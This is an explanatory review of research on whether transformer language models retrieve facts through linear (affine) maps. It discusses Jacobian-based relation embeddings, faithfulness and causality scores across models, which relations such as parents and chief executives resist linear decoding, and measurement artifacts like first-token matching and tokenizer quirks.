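# Relations that resist linear decoding in language models

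## What does it mean to decode a relation linearly, and how is it tested?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In learning to do this, it picks up many facts. Given "The capital of France is", for example, a reasonably capable model continues with "Paris". Researchers who study how a network stores such a fact usually write it as a triple of subject (France), relation (capital city) and object (Paris). Between reading the subject and naming the object, the network carries out many layers of nonlinear arithmetic. For some relations, though, one matrix multiplication and one addition, the same for every subject, give the same answers as those layers. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found such a shortcut for about half of the 47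 relations they tried. For others, such as a company's chief executive, they found none that worked, even on companies whose chief executive the model named correctly.

In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each token of the input has its own vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, which every layer reads and updates. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Multi-layer perceptrons process one token at a time, and earlier research suggests they are the main store of facts. Over the early and middle layers, the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" comes to include facts about him, such as that he played the trumpet and was born in Alton, Illinois, a process called enrichment. After the last layer, a decoder head, written D below, turns the final hidden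 state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the model's prediction.

### The original idea: concepts as vectors, relations as matrices

Researchers used matrices to represent relations before the transformer existed. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) gave every concept a vector and every relation a matrix, and multiplied a concept's vector by a relation's matrix to get to the related concept. Their simplest case is arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, with counting that wraps round after 9. If the ten digits sit on a circle at intervals of 36 degrees, "+3" is a rotation by 108 degrees, which takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees. Their program learned an equivalent layout from 70 of the 90 possible triples and then completed all 90. They also tried two family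 trees with 24 people, 12 relations such as father and aunt, and 112 triples. Three dimensions were enough, and the program still answered everything correctly when they held 12 triples back from training.

Training in that scheme pulls the product of matrix and vector towards the right concept and pushes it away from the wrong ones. Without the push, all the vectors or matrices shrink to zero, which satisfies the pull perfectly but is useless. One question in the family trees has two right answers because Colin has two aunts, and the product landed closer to both of them than to anyone else. Even so, Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Extracting Distributed Representations of Concepts and Relations from Positive and Negative Propositions*, conceded that their original formulation could not properly handle questions with several correct answers.

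Relations can also be modeled by addition instead of multiplication. As *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) recounts, Mikolov and colleagues showed in 2013 that relations such as country to capital or male to female correspond roughly to adding a fixed vector to a word's vector. An affine map, o ≈ Ws + b, combines the two operations by multiplying the subject's vector s by a matrix W and adding a vector b that is the same for every subject. In the literature on language models, "linear" nearly always means affine in this sense, and a linear relational embedding (LRE) is an affine map for a single relation.

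Paccanaro and Hinton could train vectors and matrices together until multiplying a vector by a relation's matrix gave the right result. Nobody trains a language model to make its hidden states fit one matrix per relation, so whether they do has to be tested, and the answer can differ between relations.

### Reading the map off the model

Hernandez and colleagues start with a prompt template, such as "[subject] plays the" for the relation between musicians and instruments, and eight known subject–object pairs drawn at random. Each pair takes a turn as the query, preceded by the other seven as solved examples, so that the model is likely to name an instrument rather than some other plausible word. For each query, they record two vectors. The first, s, is the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, after a layer that they choose separately for each relation. It has to be the last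 token because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in "Miles Davis" only the state at "Davis" can reflect the whole name. The second, o, is the final-layer state from which the decoder head predicts the next token.

Everything the network does on the way from s to o is some function F, so that o = F(s, c), with c for the surrounding text. F is nonlinear, but a smooth function looks straight from close enough. The Jacobian J, a matrix of derivatives, records how much each entry of o changes when an entry of s changes slightly, and it gives a tangent to F at any one subject's state s₀:

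F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + J(s − s₀)

Multiplied out, this is a matrix times s plus a constant, an affine map. A tangent taken at Miles Davis need not fit Cat Stevens, of course, and the hypothesis under test is that for some relations it nearly does. To smooth out the peculiarities of single subjects, Hernandez and colleagues average over the eight examples:

W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

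The averages recover the right map if F's departures from a straight line, in both value and slope, cancel out across subjects. If the departures are systematic, more examples will not remove the error. In practice, scores level off after about five examples, and Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues say on their project page, *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer LMs*, that five are enough. They used eight in the experiments because no more would fit on one graphics card.

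This method involves no training. A trained probe (a small classifier fitted to hidden states) can learn to solve the task itself, and so overstate what the network holds, whereas the averaged Jacobian is computed directly from the network. Hernandez and colleagues compared the method with four alternatives: decoding s directly, adding a constant without a matrix, fitting a linear regression to the same eight examples, and applying the same Jacobian method to the subject's raw embedding, before any layer had enriched it. The full method did better than all four in every one of the four categories of relation. The raw embedding's poor results suggest that the map does not simply derive the answer from the spelling of the name.

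### The slope factor and the anchor

One correction turned out to be necessary. Transformers apply layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before the next computation uses it. A change in the length of s therefore does not pass through as a change in the length of o, and the Jacobian can get the direction of a change right while understating its size. Hernandez and colleagues checked this by comparing the real change in output between pairs of subjects with the change that W predicts. The real one was larger by a factor of about 2.5 for athletes and their sports, and of 4.2 for countries and their capitals. So they multiply the matrix by a slope factor β greater than 1:

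LRE(s) = βWs + b

What β does is easier to see in a form due to Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They split the map into a subject term, βWs, and an anchor, the constant that every subject shares. In their version the anchor contains β as well, b_β = mean of [F(sᵢ) − βJᵢsᵢ], and the sum rearranges to

LRE(s) = mean of F(sᵢ) + β · mean of [Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

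The first part is the average output over the eight reference subjects. Only the second part depends on which subject one is asking about, and it is exactly the part that the Jacobian understates. At β = 1 the average output therefore tends to outweigh it, and the map returns much the same object for everyone. Raising β gives the individual subject more say. (The formula that Hernandez and colleagues print leaves β out of the constant. The two versions agree at β = 1 and otherwise differ by a fixed vector, the same for every subject.)

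Hernandez and colleagues tested a range of β values on GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model from 2021. At β = 0, only the constant is left and all subjects must get the same answer, yet the map still agreed with the model 17% of the time, averaged over relations. Agreement rose to 43% at β = 1 and 59% at 2.25, then fell to 52% by 5. The map's tendency at β = 1 to give all subjects the same answer is therefore only partial. Hernandez and colleagues chose 2.25 for all relations in GPT-J. Rohweder and colleagues instead choose β separately for each relation and attribute that practice to the earlier paper, which in fact fixes β once per model.

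However, the anchor seems to determine which kind of answer the map gives, and the subject term seems to supply the country. Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model, gets both cities right. With β set to 3, the full map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries, and the anchor alone gave none. Combining the capital anchor with the subject term from the largest-city map also gave 12 correct capitals. The samples are small, and the team chose β = 3 after looking at an earlier run with some of the same subjects, so the exact counts deserve little weight.

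### Faithfulness, with a small example

Hernandez and colleagues call a map faithful to the extent that it predicts what the model predicts. For a subject outside the eight examples, take the top-scoring token from the model's own final state and the top-scoring token from the map's output:

argmax D(F(s, c)) = argmax D(LRE(s)) ?

Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the linear approximation and the language model have the same top prediction. Each prediction is chosen from the whole vocabulary, but only the first token of the object is compared, and this simplification causes problems for some relations.

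Suppose a toy model has hidden states of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. Its decoder head scores an output state (x, y) as x for Paris, y for Rome and −x − y for Canberra. Let W be a matrix that swaps the two coordinates, and let the Jacobian be the same at every reference subject. Let the reference states average to zero, so that the constant is the average output, (4, 1). The numbers are invented.

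| Subject | s | Ws | Output at β = 1 | Answer | Output at β = 2 | Answer | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (6, 1) | Paris | (8, 1) | Paris | Paris |
| Italy | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (4, 3) | Paris | (4, 5) | Rome | Rome |
| Australia | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (5, 0) | Paris | (6, −1) | Paris | Canberra |

At β = 1, the average output favors Paris so strongly that the linear approximation gives Paris for all three countries, and faithfulness is one in three. Setting β = 2 doubles the subject term, which corrects the answer for Italy and raises faithfulness to two in three. Australia stays wrong at any positive β because increasing β raises the score for Paris but leaves the score for Canberra at −5. The toy model itself answers Canberra, so its real function must curve somewhere between the reference subjects and Australia, and the averaged tangent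 does not capture that curve.

### Causality

A map could predict the model's answers without resembling anything the model uses. To guard against this, Hernandez and colleagues run the map backwards. They pick a new object, say guitar, and compute how the state for Miles Davis would have to change for the map to return it. Then they put the edited state into the network in place of the original and let the remaining layers run. The edit is

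Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

where o is the output state for Miles Davis and o′ the output state of some other subject whose object really is the guitar. The edit succeeds if the model's own top token is now the new object:

argmax D(F(s + Δs, c)) = o′ ?

Causality is the share of edits that succeed. In the toy example, suppose the map reproduces the model's output states exactly for France and Italy. Changing France's answer to Rome then means moving the output from (8, 1) to (4, 5), a difference of (−4, 4). Undoing the swap gives (4, −4). Inverting the map exactly would also require dividing by β, which gives (2, −2), and adding this to France's state gives exactly Italy's state. Hernandez and colleagues skip the division because they found that a larger change works better, so their edit would overshoot to (4, −2).

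Inverting W directly can amplify noise. Any matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch by a different factor along each axis, and another rotation. The stretch factors are its singular values, and the inverse divides by them. If W shrinks an axis to a thousandth of its length, the inverse stretches that axis a thousandfold, along with any noise on it, and a large matrix has many such axes. So Hernandez and colleagues keep only the largest singular values, which gives a low-rank pseudoinverse W†. The number they keep varies by relation. In GPT-J, it ranges from 17 for the gender of a first name to 243 for the antonym of an adjective. As they keep more singular values, causality improves up to about 256 and then declines, while faithfulness holds steady.

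As a ceiling for the causality test, Hernandez and colleagues replace the original subject's state with the other subject's actual state, such as Miles Davis's with Cat Stevens's. In the relations for which they plot the comparison, editing with the inverted map closely matches this ceiling across layers, which is good evidence that the map captures something the network uses. Faithfulness and causality are also correlated across relations (0.84 in GPT-J), but causality is higher for almost all of them, averaging 81% against 59% for faithfulness. This is probably because the edit only has to move the state far enough in roughly the right direction for the network to produce the new answer, whereas faithfulness requires the map to produce the answer by itself. A relation can therefore have a fairly high causality score and a poor map. They also chose the layer for each relation by its causality,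 so a different layer might have given higher faithfulness.

A map that passes both tests has practical uses, such as recovering the true answer when a prompt misleads the model. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the capital again. The model's top answer was correct for 2% of 11,891 such prompts. The relation's map, applied to the hidden state of the subject's last mention, ranked the correct object first for 54%.

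### The 47 relations and the filter

Most later work on the question uses the dataset that Hernandez and colleagues built for this study. One of its four categories contains bias relations, which record stereotypes, so the "correct" object for these relations is the stereotyped one.

| Category | Relations | Example | Facts | Facts GPT-J answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | company to headquarters | 9,696 | 4,652 |
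| Commonsense | 8 | fruit to outside colour | 374 | 219 |
| Linguistic | 6 | verb to past tense | 806 | 507 |
| Bias | 7 | occupation to gender | 213 | 96 |

Six of the factual relations come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the other twenty from CounterFact, an earlier collection for research on model editing. The team wrote the remaining three categories. They ran the full procedure 24 times per relation, each time with a different random set of eight examples, mainly on GPT-J but also on GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B. The wording of the prompt made little difference. Four ways of asking for a capital gave faithfulness between 84% and 87%, and three ways of asking for an occupation gave 41% to 46%.

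The last column of the table matters most for what follows. Before scoring a map, Hernandez and colleagues discard every fact that the model gets wrong, which is about half of them for GPT-J. The share is much larger for some relations. GPT-J correctly names the father of about 206 of the 991 people in the dataset, and the chief executive of about 90 of the 298 companies.

Faithfulness can be measured without this filter, since it compares the map with the model and not with the truth. But a low score would then be hard to interpret. GPT-J would be guessing for four fathers in five, and a guess may depend on the sound of a surname or on the examples in the prompt. We would learn little about how the network retrieves facts from a map that failed to reproduce such guesses, because often no fact would have been retrieved. After filtering, only cases where the model gives the right object remain.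 For fathers, the map still misses nine in ten of these, and wrong answers by the model cannot explain that. The network gets from the person to the father in some way that this particular affine map does not capture.

The argument is weaker where a correct guess is likely, as with gender, which has two possible objects. The filter leaves some relations with very few cases, such as about ten for the election years of American presidents. It also selects for subjects the model knows well, which may not be typical of the relation.

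Some later studies changed the method. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) keeps the filter and the first-token criterion but fits the affine map directly to pairs of hidden states. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) also learns the map instead of taking it from the Jacobian, and defines faithfulness as accuracy on the object's token. Rohweder and colleagues keep the Jacobian but describe no correctness filter, and they score every row of a relation against whatever the model answers. Their score of 7% for fathers in OLMo-3-7B therefore includes people whose father the model gets wrong, unlike the 7% that Hernandez and colleagues report for GPT-J.

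## Which relations fail, and do they fail in every model?

The relations that GPT-J decodes worst are a company's chief executive, a person's father and mother, and the evolutions of Pokémon (video-game creatures, many of which develop into other creatures). Hernandez and colleagues score each relation's faithfulness, and the scores span nearly the whole scale.

| Faithfulness in GPT-J | Relations |
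|---|---|
| below 0.20 | company's chief executive 0.06, father 0.07, mother 0.14, Pokémon evolution 0.15 |
| 0.20–0.39 | company headquarters 0.21, task done by tool 0.29, superhero's archnemesis 0.30, product's maker 0.31, landmark's country 0.36 |
| 0.40–0.59 | star's constellation 0.41, athlete's position 0.42, city's country 0.44, superhero's secret identity 0.44, occupation 0.49, type of person for a task 0.49, food's country 0.51, president's election year 0.52, president's birth year 0.54, work location 0.55, landmark's continent 0.56, word's last letter 0.57, word's first letter 0.58, country's currency 0.58, musician's instrument 0.59 |
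| 0.60–0.79 | word's sentiment 0.63, university attended 0.64, lead singer's band 0.64, native language 0.65, fruit's inside colour 0.65, occupation's typical age 0.68, antonym 0.69, athlete's sport 0.76, characteristic's gender 0.77, fruit's outside colour 0.78 |
| 0.80 and above | name's gender 0.80, name's religion 0.80, object's superclass 0.85, substance's phase 0.87, capital 0.88, country's language 0.88, largest city 0.92, name's birthplace 0.92, superlative 0.93, past tense 0.95, comparative 0.98, occupation's gender 0.98 |

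(One of the 47 relations, the gender associated with a university degree, is missing, probably because GPT-J gives too few of the expected answers to build a map.)

The usual summary, that about half of the relations have a good map, depends on a cut-off of 60%, which 22 of the 46 relations in the table pass. With a cut-off of 50%, 31 would pass, or about two thirds. The scores show no obvious break at either point, so "linear" and "nonlinear" are better thought of as two ends of a scale.

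The lowest scores are well established, at least for GPT-J. Changing the eight examples typically moves the scores for chief executives and fathers by about three percentage points, compared with twenty for the election years of presidents. A score of 0.06 means that the map matches GPT-J on about five of the roughly eighty companies left for testing, even though it only has to match the first token of the chief executive's name, which is often just a first name.

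The relations with low faithfulness fall into two groups when compared on causality. For chief executives, fathers, mothers and Pokémon, edits based on the inverted map succeed only 25% to 39% of the time, against an average of 81% over all relations. But for the task done by a tool, where faithfulness is only 0.29, 76% of edits succeed, as do 89% for a city's country and 98% for a country's currency. In these three cases the matrix seems to have found directions that the network uses. The edit depends only on the difference between two output states and doesn't involve the anchor or the slope factor, so one of those may be causing the low faithfulness. That explanation doesn't work for chief executives and parents, because both the map and its inverse do badly.

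### Would another linear method have worked?

On chief executives, none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried got above 6%. How much this adds to the case against a linear map depends on the method:

- The logit lens, which decodes the subject's state directly, could work only if the executive's name were already that state's top token.
- Translation, a constant without a matrix, could work only if all companies stood at roughly the same offset from their chief executives.
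- Linear regression on eight examples has to fit a matrix with millions of entries. Countless matrices reproduce eight pairs perfectly, and there is little reason to expect the chosen one to be right about a ninth company.
- The Jacobian method on raw embeddings tests only whether the company's name alone is enough.

Hernandez and colleagues also looked at other layers and other draws of examples for the full Jacobian method, and chief executives still failed.

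*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* tests regression more fairly, fitting the map to three quarters of a relation's facts and testing it on the rest. It uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large matrix entries. Over 28 relations with at least 41 facts each, the maps reached an average faithfulness of 0.53 to 0.56 in four instruction-tuned models (versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen with seven or eight billion parameters). Always giving the model's most frequent answer would have scored about 0.20. On the same 28 relations, the maps that Hernandez and colleagues built from eight examples in GPT-J average 0.52. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it doesn't suggest that too few examples limited the Jacobian method.

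For individual relations, the same paper reports a different measure, the gain in cosine similarity, which is how much closer in direction the map's output is to the object's vector than the subject's vector was. The gain is 0.62 for chief executives and 0.69 for fathers, compared with 0.92 for constellations and for the makers of products, and 0.94 for the countries of landmarks. So the map moves a company's vector a good way towards its chief executive's. The output may land in the region of people's names without being closest to the right one, which would explain why the top token is so rarely correct.

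Constellations have a high gain of 0.92, but the Jacobian map's faithfulness for them in GPT-J is only 0.41. The two measures are strongly correlated across relations (between 0.86 and 0.90 in each of the four models), but a good direction does not guarantee the right top token.

An average can also hide subjects for which the map works. The gap between the best-fitting and worst-fitting quarter of subjects was especially wide for headquarters, mothers, fathers and the makers of products, so a single relation may really be several, each with its own map. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* tested this on products by fitting separate maps for car makers and for software and technology companies. The gain in cosine similarity rose by only 0.018 and 0.009. Nobody seems to have tried this with parents or chief executives.

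Several quite different methods have failed to find a linear map for the chief executive relation, but this does not prove that none exists. Even the larger regressions had fewer training pairs than the hidden state has dimensions, so the data did not determine a unique matrix.

### Do other models fail on the same relations?

Hernandez and colleagues ranked the relations by faithfulness in each of their three models. The rankings correlate at 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2-XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 between GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B. So a relation that is hard to decode linearly in one model tends to be hard in another, with a fair number of exceptions.

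These figures are hard to interpret precisely because each model is tested only on the facts it gets right, and those differ between models. LLaMA-13B names the right father for about 676 people, GPT-J for 206 and GPT-2-XL for 109. GPT-2-XL gets only about 15 chief executives right, and eight of those are used to build the map, which leaves about seven to test it. Some of the disagreement between models must be noise from samples this small. On the other hand, GPT-J and GPT-2-XL appear to split the objects into tokens identically, which may make them look more alike than they are. Hernandez and colleagues left out the two relations involving years for LLaMA-13B, whose tokenizer splits years into single digits.

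The pattern also appears in Mamba, a recurrent language model that has no attention heads or multi-layer perceptrons and carries information forward in a running state. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, built maps for the 26 factual relations in a version with 2.8 billion parameters. Faithfulness exceeded 50% for 10 of the 26, compared with 11 in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size, and 13 in the published scores for GPT-J. In both Mamba and Pythia, the maps did poorly on relations with a large range. The details of attention are therefore probably not what makes these relations difficult.

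Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, add two early OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters. They rely mainly on causality, because a model that keeps predicting the same token can make faithfulness look high. They rank five relations by their results at the end of training, from best to worst: largest city, currency, headquarters, chief executive, constellation. The order is the same for causality in GPT-J (0.99, 0.98, 0.49, 0.31 and 0.27). Constellation scores lower there than chief executive on causality but seven times as high on faithfulness, so whether a relation counts as linear can depend on the test.

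*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on properties such as a text's language, tense and truthfulness. Rohweder and colleagues report that the results vary with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the relation. Hernandez and colleagues had found that phrasing made little difference, but they tested this on only three factual relations and one grammatical one. The new study also uses a stricter test, comparing the whole distribution of predictions instead of just the top token, so the two findings may not conflict.

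### Old failures in a newer model

In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues published the most recent scores for individual relations, for OLMo-3-7B. The scores cover 28 relations whose subjects are names or named entities, such as people, countries and companies, and exclude all linguistic and commonsense relations. The table sorts the relations by the change in score from GPT-J, with the largest rise first.

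| Relation | Distinct objects | GPT-J | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's country | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Landmark's country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Product's maker | 30 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Landmark's continent | 5 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Company headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Musician's instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Native language | 30 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| President's election year | 18 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
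| Occupation | 31 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Lead singer's band | 21 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| President's birth year | 15 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Athlete's position | 14 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Pokémon evolution | 44 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Name's religion | 5 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Country's language | 14 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Superhero's secret identity | 100 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Star's constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
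| Name's birthplace | 8 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Superhero's archnemesis | 90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| University attended | 69 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Country's currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Name's gender | 2 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The average over the 28 relations rises from 0.52 to 0.66, and 19 of them improve, but this does not establish that the newer model is more linear. Rohweder and colleagues tried 36 combinations of layer and slope factor for each relation and kept the one that scored best on the same subjects they report. They also scored the map on the subjects they had used to build it. Hernandez and colleagues used one slope factor throughout, chose the layer by causality and tested on other subjects. These differences favour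 OLMo-3-7B. The missing filter for correct answers could raise or lower its scores, since a map may miss a model's wild guess but can easily match a default answer that the model gives for every subject.

Some of the rises are still large enough to matter. The score for the country of a landmark rose from 0.36 to 0.80, the maker of a product from 0.31 to 0.68, and headquarters from 0.21 to 0.54. All three now look like relations for which a usable linear map can exist, whether the improvement comes from the model or the tuning, although they looked like clear failures on GPT-J's numbers alone. The rise for the continents of landmarks means less because 74% of the answers in the dataset are Antarctica, which is why Merullo and colleagues dropped that relation.

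Chief executives, fathers and mothers still score lowest, at 0.05, 0.07 and 0.07. The generous tuning strengthens this finding, because even the best of 36 settings scored close to zero. The lack of a filter weakens it, but Rohweder and colleagues report that their maps for parents almost never produce the true father or mother, so the failure extends to parents the model does know. GPT-J's filtered scores are consistent with this. Scores for archnemeses, secret identities and constellations also hardly change, though they are higher.

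The apparent decline for the gender of a name deserves little attention because the test set is so small. The dataset has 19 names and GPT-J gets 11 of them right, so after eight are used to build the map, only three remain for testing. The decline for currency is slightly more likely to be real. In a separate experiment with a fixed layer, Rohweder and colleagues' map gave the right currency for only 1 of 10 countries, and larger slope factors made the result worse. Yet currency ranked second of five relations by causality in the earlier OLMo models. As in GPT-J, it seems possible to change the model's answer through the map even where the map cannot give the answer itself.

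Overall, the relations rank similarly in the two columns, with a correlation of about 0.78. Despite the gap in years and the change of method, the columns agree about as closely as the three older models do with each other.

### Which generalisations hold up?

Hernandez and colleagues observed that the worst relations were those whose objects are names of people or companies. The finding about people has held up well, since no relation that leads to the name of a person or fictional character scores above 0.50 in either model. The finding about companies rests on the relation between products and their makers, and is doubtful because that relation scores 0.68 in OLMo-3-7B.

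They suggested the size of the range as a possible reason, and Sen Sharma and colleagues saw the same tendency in Mamba and Pythia. The four relations with the largest ranges (fathers, mothers, chief executives and headquarters) are among GPT-J's five worst. Among relations with smaller ranges, size is a poor predictor of the score. GPT-J scores 0.93 on superlatives, with 79 distinct objects, and 0.95 on past tenses, with 76, but 0.31 on the makers of products, with 30. Unique answers aren't enough to cause failure either, because every country in the dataset has its own capital and that relation doesn't fail.

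People also often say that grammar is linear and factual knowledge is not. The claim about grammar has good support if it means inflection (changes in a word's form, such as big to bigger). *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* reports similar results for English in Llama-7b, whose layers run attention and perceptrons in sequence rather than side by side as GPT-J's do. For plurals, a matrix without an added constant did about as well as the full affine map in eight other languages, including Hungarian and Turkish, which build words from long chains of endings. In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) find almost perfectly linear encoding of inflection and word formation in two models of a different kind, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, and in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors from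 before the transformer. Errors were much higher for relations of meaning and for encyclopedic facts. But the study measured how word vectors relate to each other, not how a model retrieves an answer.

Not all factual relations resist linear decoding. In GPT-J, factual relations average 0.48, against 0.78 for linguistic ones, but they range from 0.06 to 0.92, and several about countries score as high as grammatical relations. Scores also vary among relations with the same kind of subject. For people, linear decoding in OLMo-3-7B scores 0.95 on the sport they play and 0.07 on their father.

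A relation can have a poor linear map even when the model knows it well. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* finds that its four models answer more accurately on relations with a better linear fit. But GPT-J gives the right constellation for 76% of stars and the right maker for 70% of products, while its maps for these relations score only 0.41 and 0.31. Its map for people's occupations scores higher, at 0.49, though the model names the right occupation for only 16% of people.

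## How far can the scores be trusted?

Some faults in measuring faithfulness make a map look better than it is, and others make it look worse. The difference matters most for relations such as fathers and chief executives. If a relation scores 0.07, a fault that inflates scores can't explain the low result, because an accurate score would be lower still. But if the fault deflates scores, the test could have missed a good map.

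### Objects that begin with the same token

Hernandez and colleagues compare only the first token of the object, so "John Smith" and "John Brown" count as the same answer. This is harmless for most relations, because in 33 of the 47, every object has its own first token under GPT-J's tokenizer. The table lists most of the exceptions.

| Relation | Distinct objects | Distinct first tokens | Ratio | Faithfulness in GPT-J |
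|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 962 | 380 | 40% | 0.14 |
| Father | 968 | 400 | 41% | 0.07 |
| University attended | 69 | 37 | 54% | 0.64 |
| President's birth year | 15 | 9 | 60% | 0.54 |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 208 | 72% | 0.06 |
| President's election year | 18 | 14 | 78% | 0.52 |
| Superhero's archnemesis | 90 | 76 | 84% | 0.30 |
| Superhero's secret identity | 100 | 89 | 89% | 0.44 |

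The paper describes the ratio as the share of objects that the first token identifies uniquely, but the ratio overstates that share. Ten fathers named John add one to the count of distinct first tokens, although "John" identifies none of them. The share of fathers with a unique first token must therefore be below 41%.

Shared first tokens should inflate scores most for the father and mother relations, because their maps get credit for the right first name whatever the surname. The maps still fail in both GPT-J and OLMo-3-7B. Scoring complete names could only lower their scores, since names that match in full also match in their first token. The same applies to the chief executive relation, to a lesser degree.

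The filter for correct answers also uses only the first token, so some of the 206 fathers counted as correct for GPT-J may be lucky guesses at a common first name. When a map fails on a lucky guess, we learn little about how the model retrieves facts. But if GPT-J often guessed the same few names, an affine map should reproduce them easily, because the anchor alone can produce a default answer. Lucky guesses therefore probably don't explain a score this low.

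For universities, by contrast, the shared token may account for the whole score. Rohweder and colleagues found that 29 of the 69 universities in the dataset begin with the token "University", and that OLMo-3-7B answers "University" for 54 of the 91 people, or 59%, which is exactly the relation's published faithfulness. A map that returned "University" for everyone, regardless of the person's hidden state, would have earned the same score. GPT-J's score of 0.64 is open to the same doubt, and Hernandez and colleagues themselves say the criterion inflates this relation's score.

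A related problem affects the scores for grammatical relations. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* describes an experiment that applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Several maps scored above 0.7 on relations they were not built for. Some of these pairs have an obvious link, such as the gender associated with an occupation and with a personal characteristic. But the map for a word's first letter also worked well on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective, so copying the start of the adjective is enough. GPT-J's 0.93 on superlatives may therefore come partly from copying, and a fair test would leave out adjectives whose superlative starts with the same token.

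Scoring by the first token occasionally underrates a map. When Rohweder and colleagues compared answers with the true capitals and largest cities, "Delhi" counted as wrong because the expected answer, New Delhi, begins with "New", and "Sao" failed to match "São" for São Paulo. But a bare "N" counted as correct for Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau. In their main comparison, these errors roughly cancelled out.

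### A perfect score for a blank space

The two relations about American presidents show how much a tokenizer can distort a result. In most tokenizers, a word carries the space before it, so " Paris" can be a single token. OLMo-3-7B's tokenizer never merges digits with the preceding space, so " 1743" splits into a bare space, "174" and "3", and the first token of every year is a space. When Rohweder and colleagues first ran the test, both the model and the map produced a space for every president, so faithfulness was 1.000 for both birth years and election years.

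They fixed this by ending the prompt with a space, so that the next token had to be part of the year. The scores fell to 0.74 for birth years and 0.79 for election years. Even these scores are generous. If the year splits into tokens as before, its first token now holds only the first three digits, so a map passes if it gets the decade right.

The problem is worse in LLaMA, which splits years into single digits. Hernandez and colleagues found that the birth years all began with the same token, "1", and the election years with either "1" or "2".

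Two faulty scores among 28 can change a paper's conclusion. Rohweder and colleagues' main result is a correlation of 0.74 between faithfulness and a measure of what each subject's hidden state evokes. With the uncorrected years, it would have been 0.42.

### Default answers and small ranges

If a relation has few possible objects, or one object is much more common than the others, a map can agree with the model often without distinguishing between subjects. OLMo-3-7B's score of 0.53 for the gender of a name means the map agreed with the model on 10 of 19 names, which is about what random guessing between the two possible answers would achieve. A score of 0.54 for company headquarters, which has 163 possible objects, is much stronger evidence that the map works.

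The relation between landmarks and their continents is an extreme case because the answer is Antarctica for 74% of the landmarks, or about 700 of 947. GPT-J gets about 797 landmarks right. Even if all 150 or so of its errors were on landmarks in Antarctica, Antarctica would still be the answer for about 550 of the 797, or 69%. GPT-J's map had a middling score of 0.56 on this relation, which is worse than always answering Antarctica would have scored.

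The obvious remedy is to report what a constant answer would score. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* does this for 79 relations, using linear maps from a compressed model trained on all the relations together. The maps averaged 0.42 on facts held out from training, against 0.30 for always guessing the most common object. They beat the constant guess on 49 relations, equalled it on 8 and did worse on the other 22. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, which compares whole distributions of predictions, notes that a similar problem can arise when a model puts nearly all its probability on a few answers.

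Hernandez and colleagues plot a random-guess baseline for each relation and find that their maps consistently score above it. They also note that relations with a high baseline tend to rank at the top and those with a low baseline at the bottom, so the ranking partly reflects how easy each relation is to guess. But a baseline near zero can't explain a failure by itself. Superlatives have 79 objects, and their map gets nearly all of them right.

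### Tuning on the test subjects

Rohweder and colleagues tuned each map for OLMo-3-7B on the same subjects they used to score it, so they state that the results do not establish how well the maps would do on new subjects. Picking the best of 36 settings favors lucky settings as well as good ones, and luck matters more when there are few subjects.

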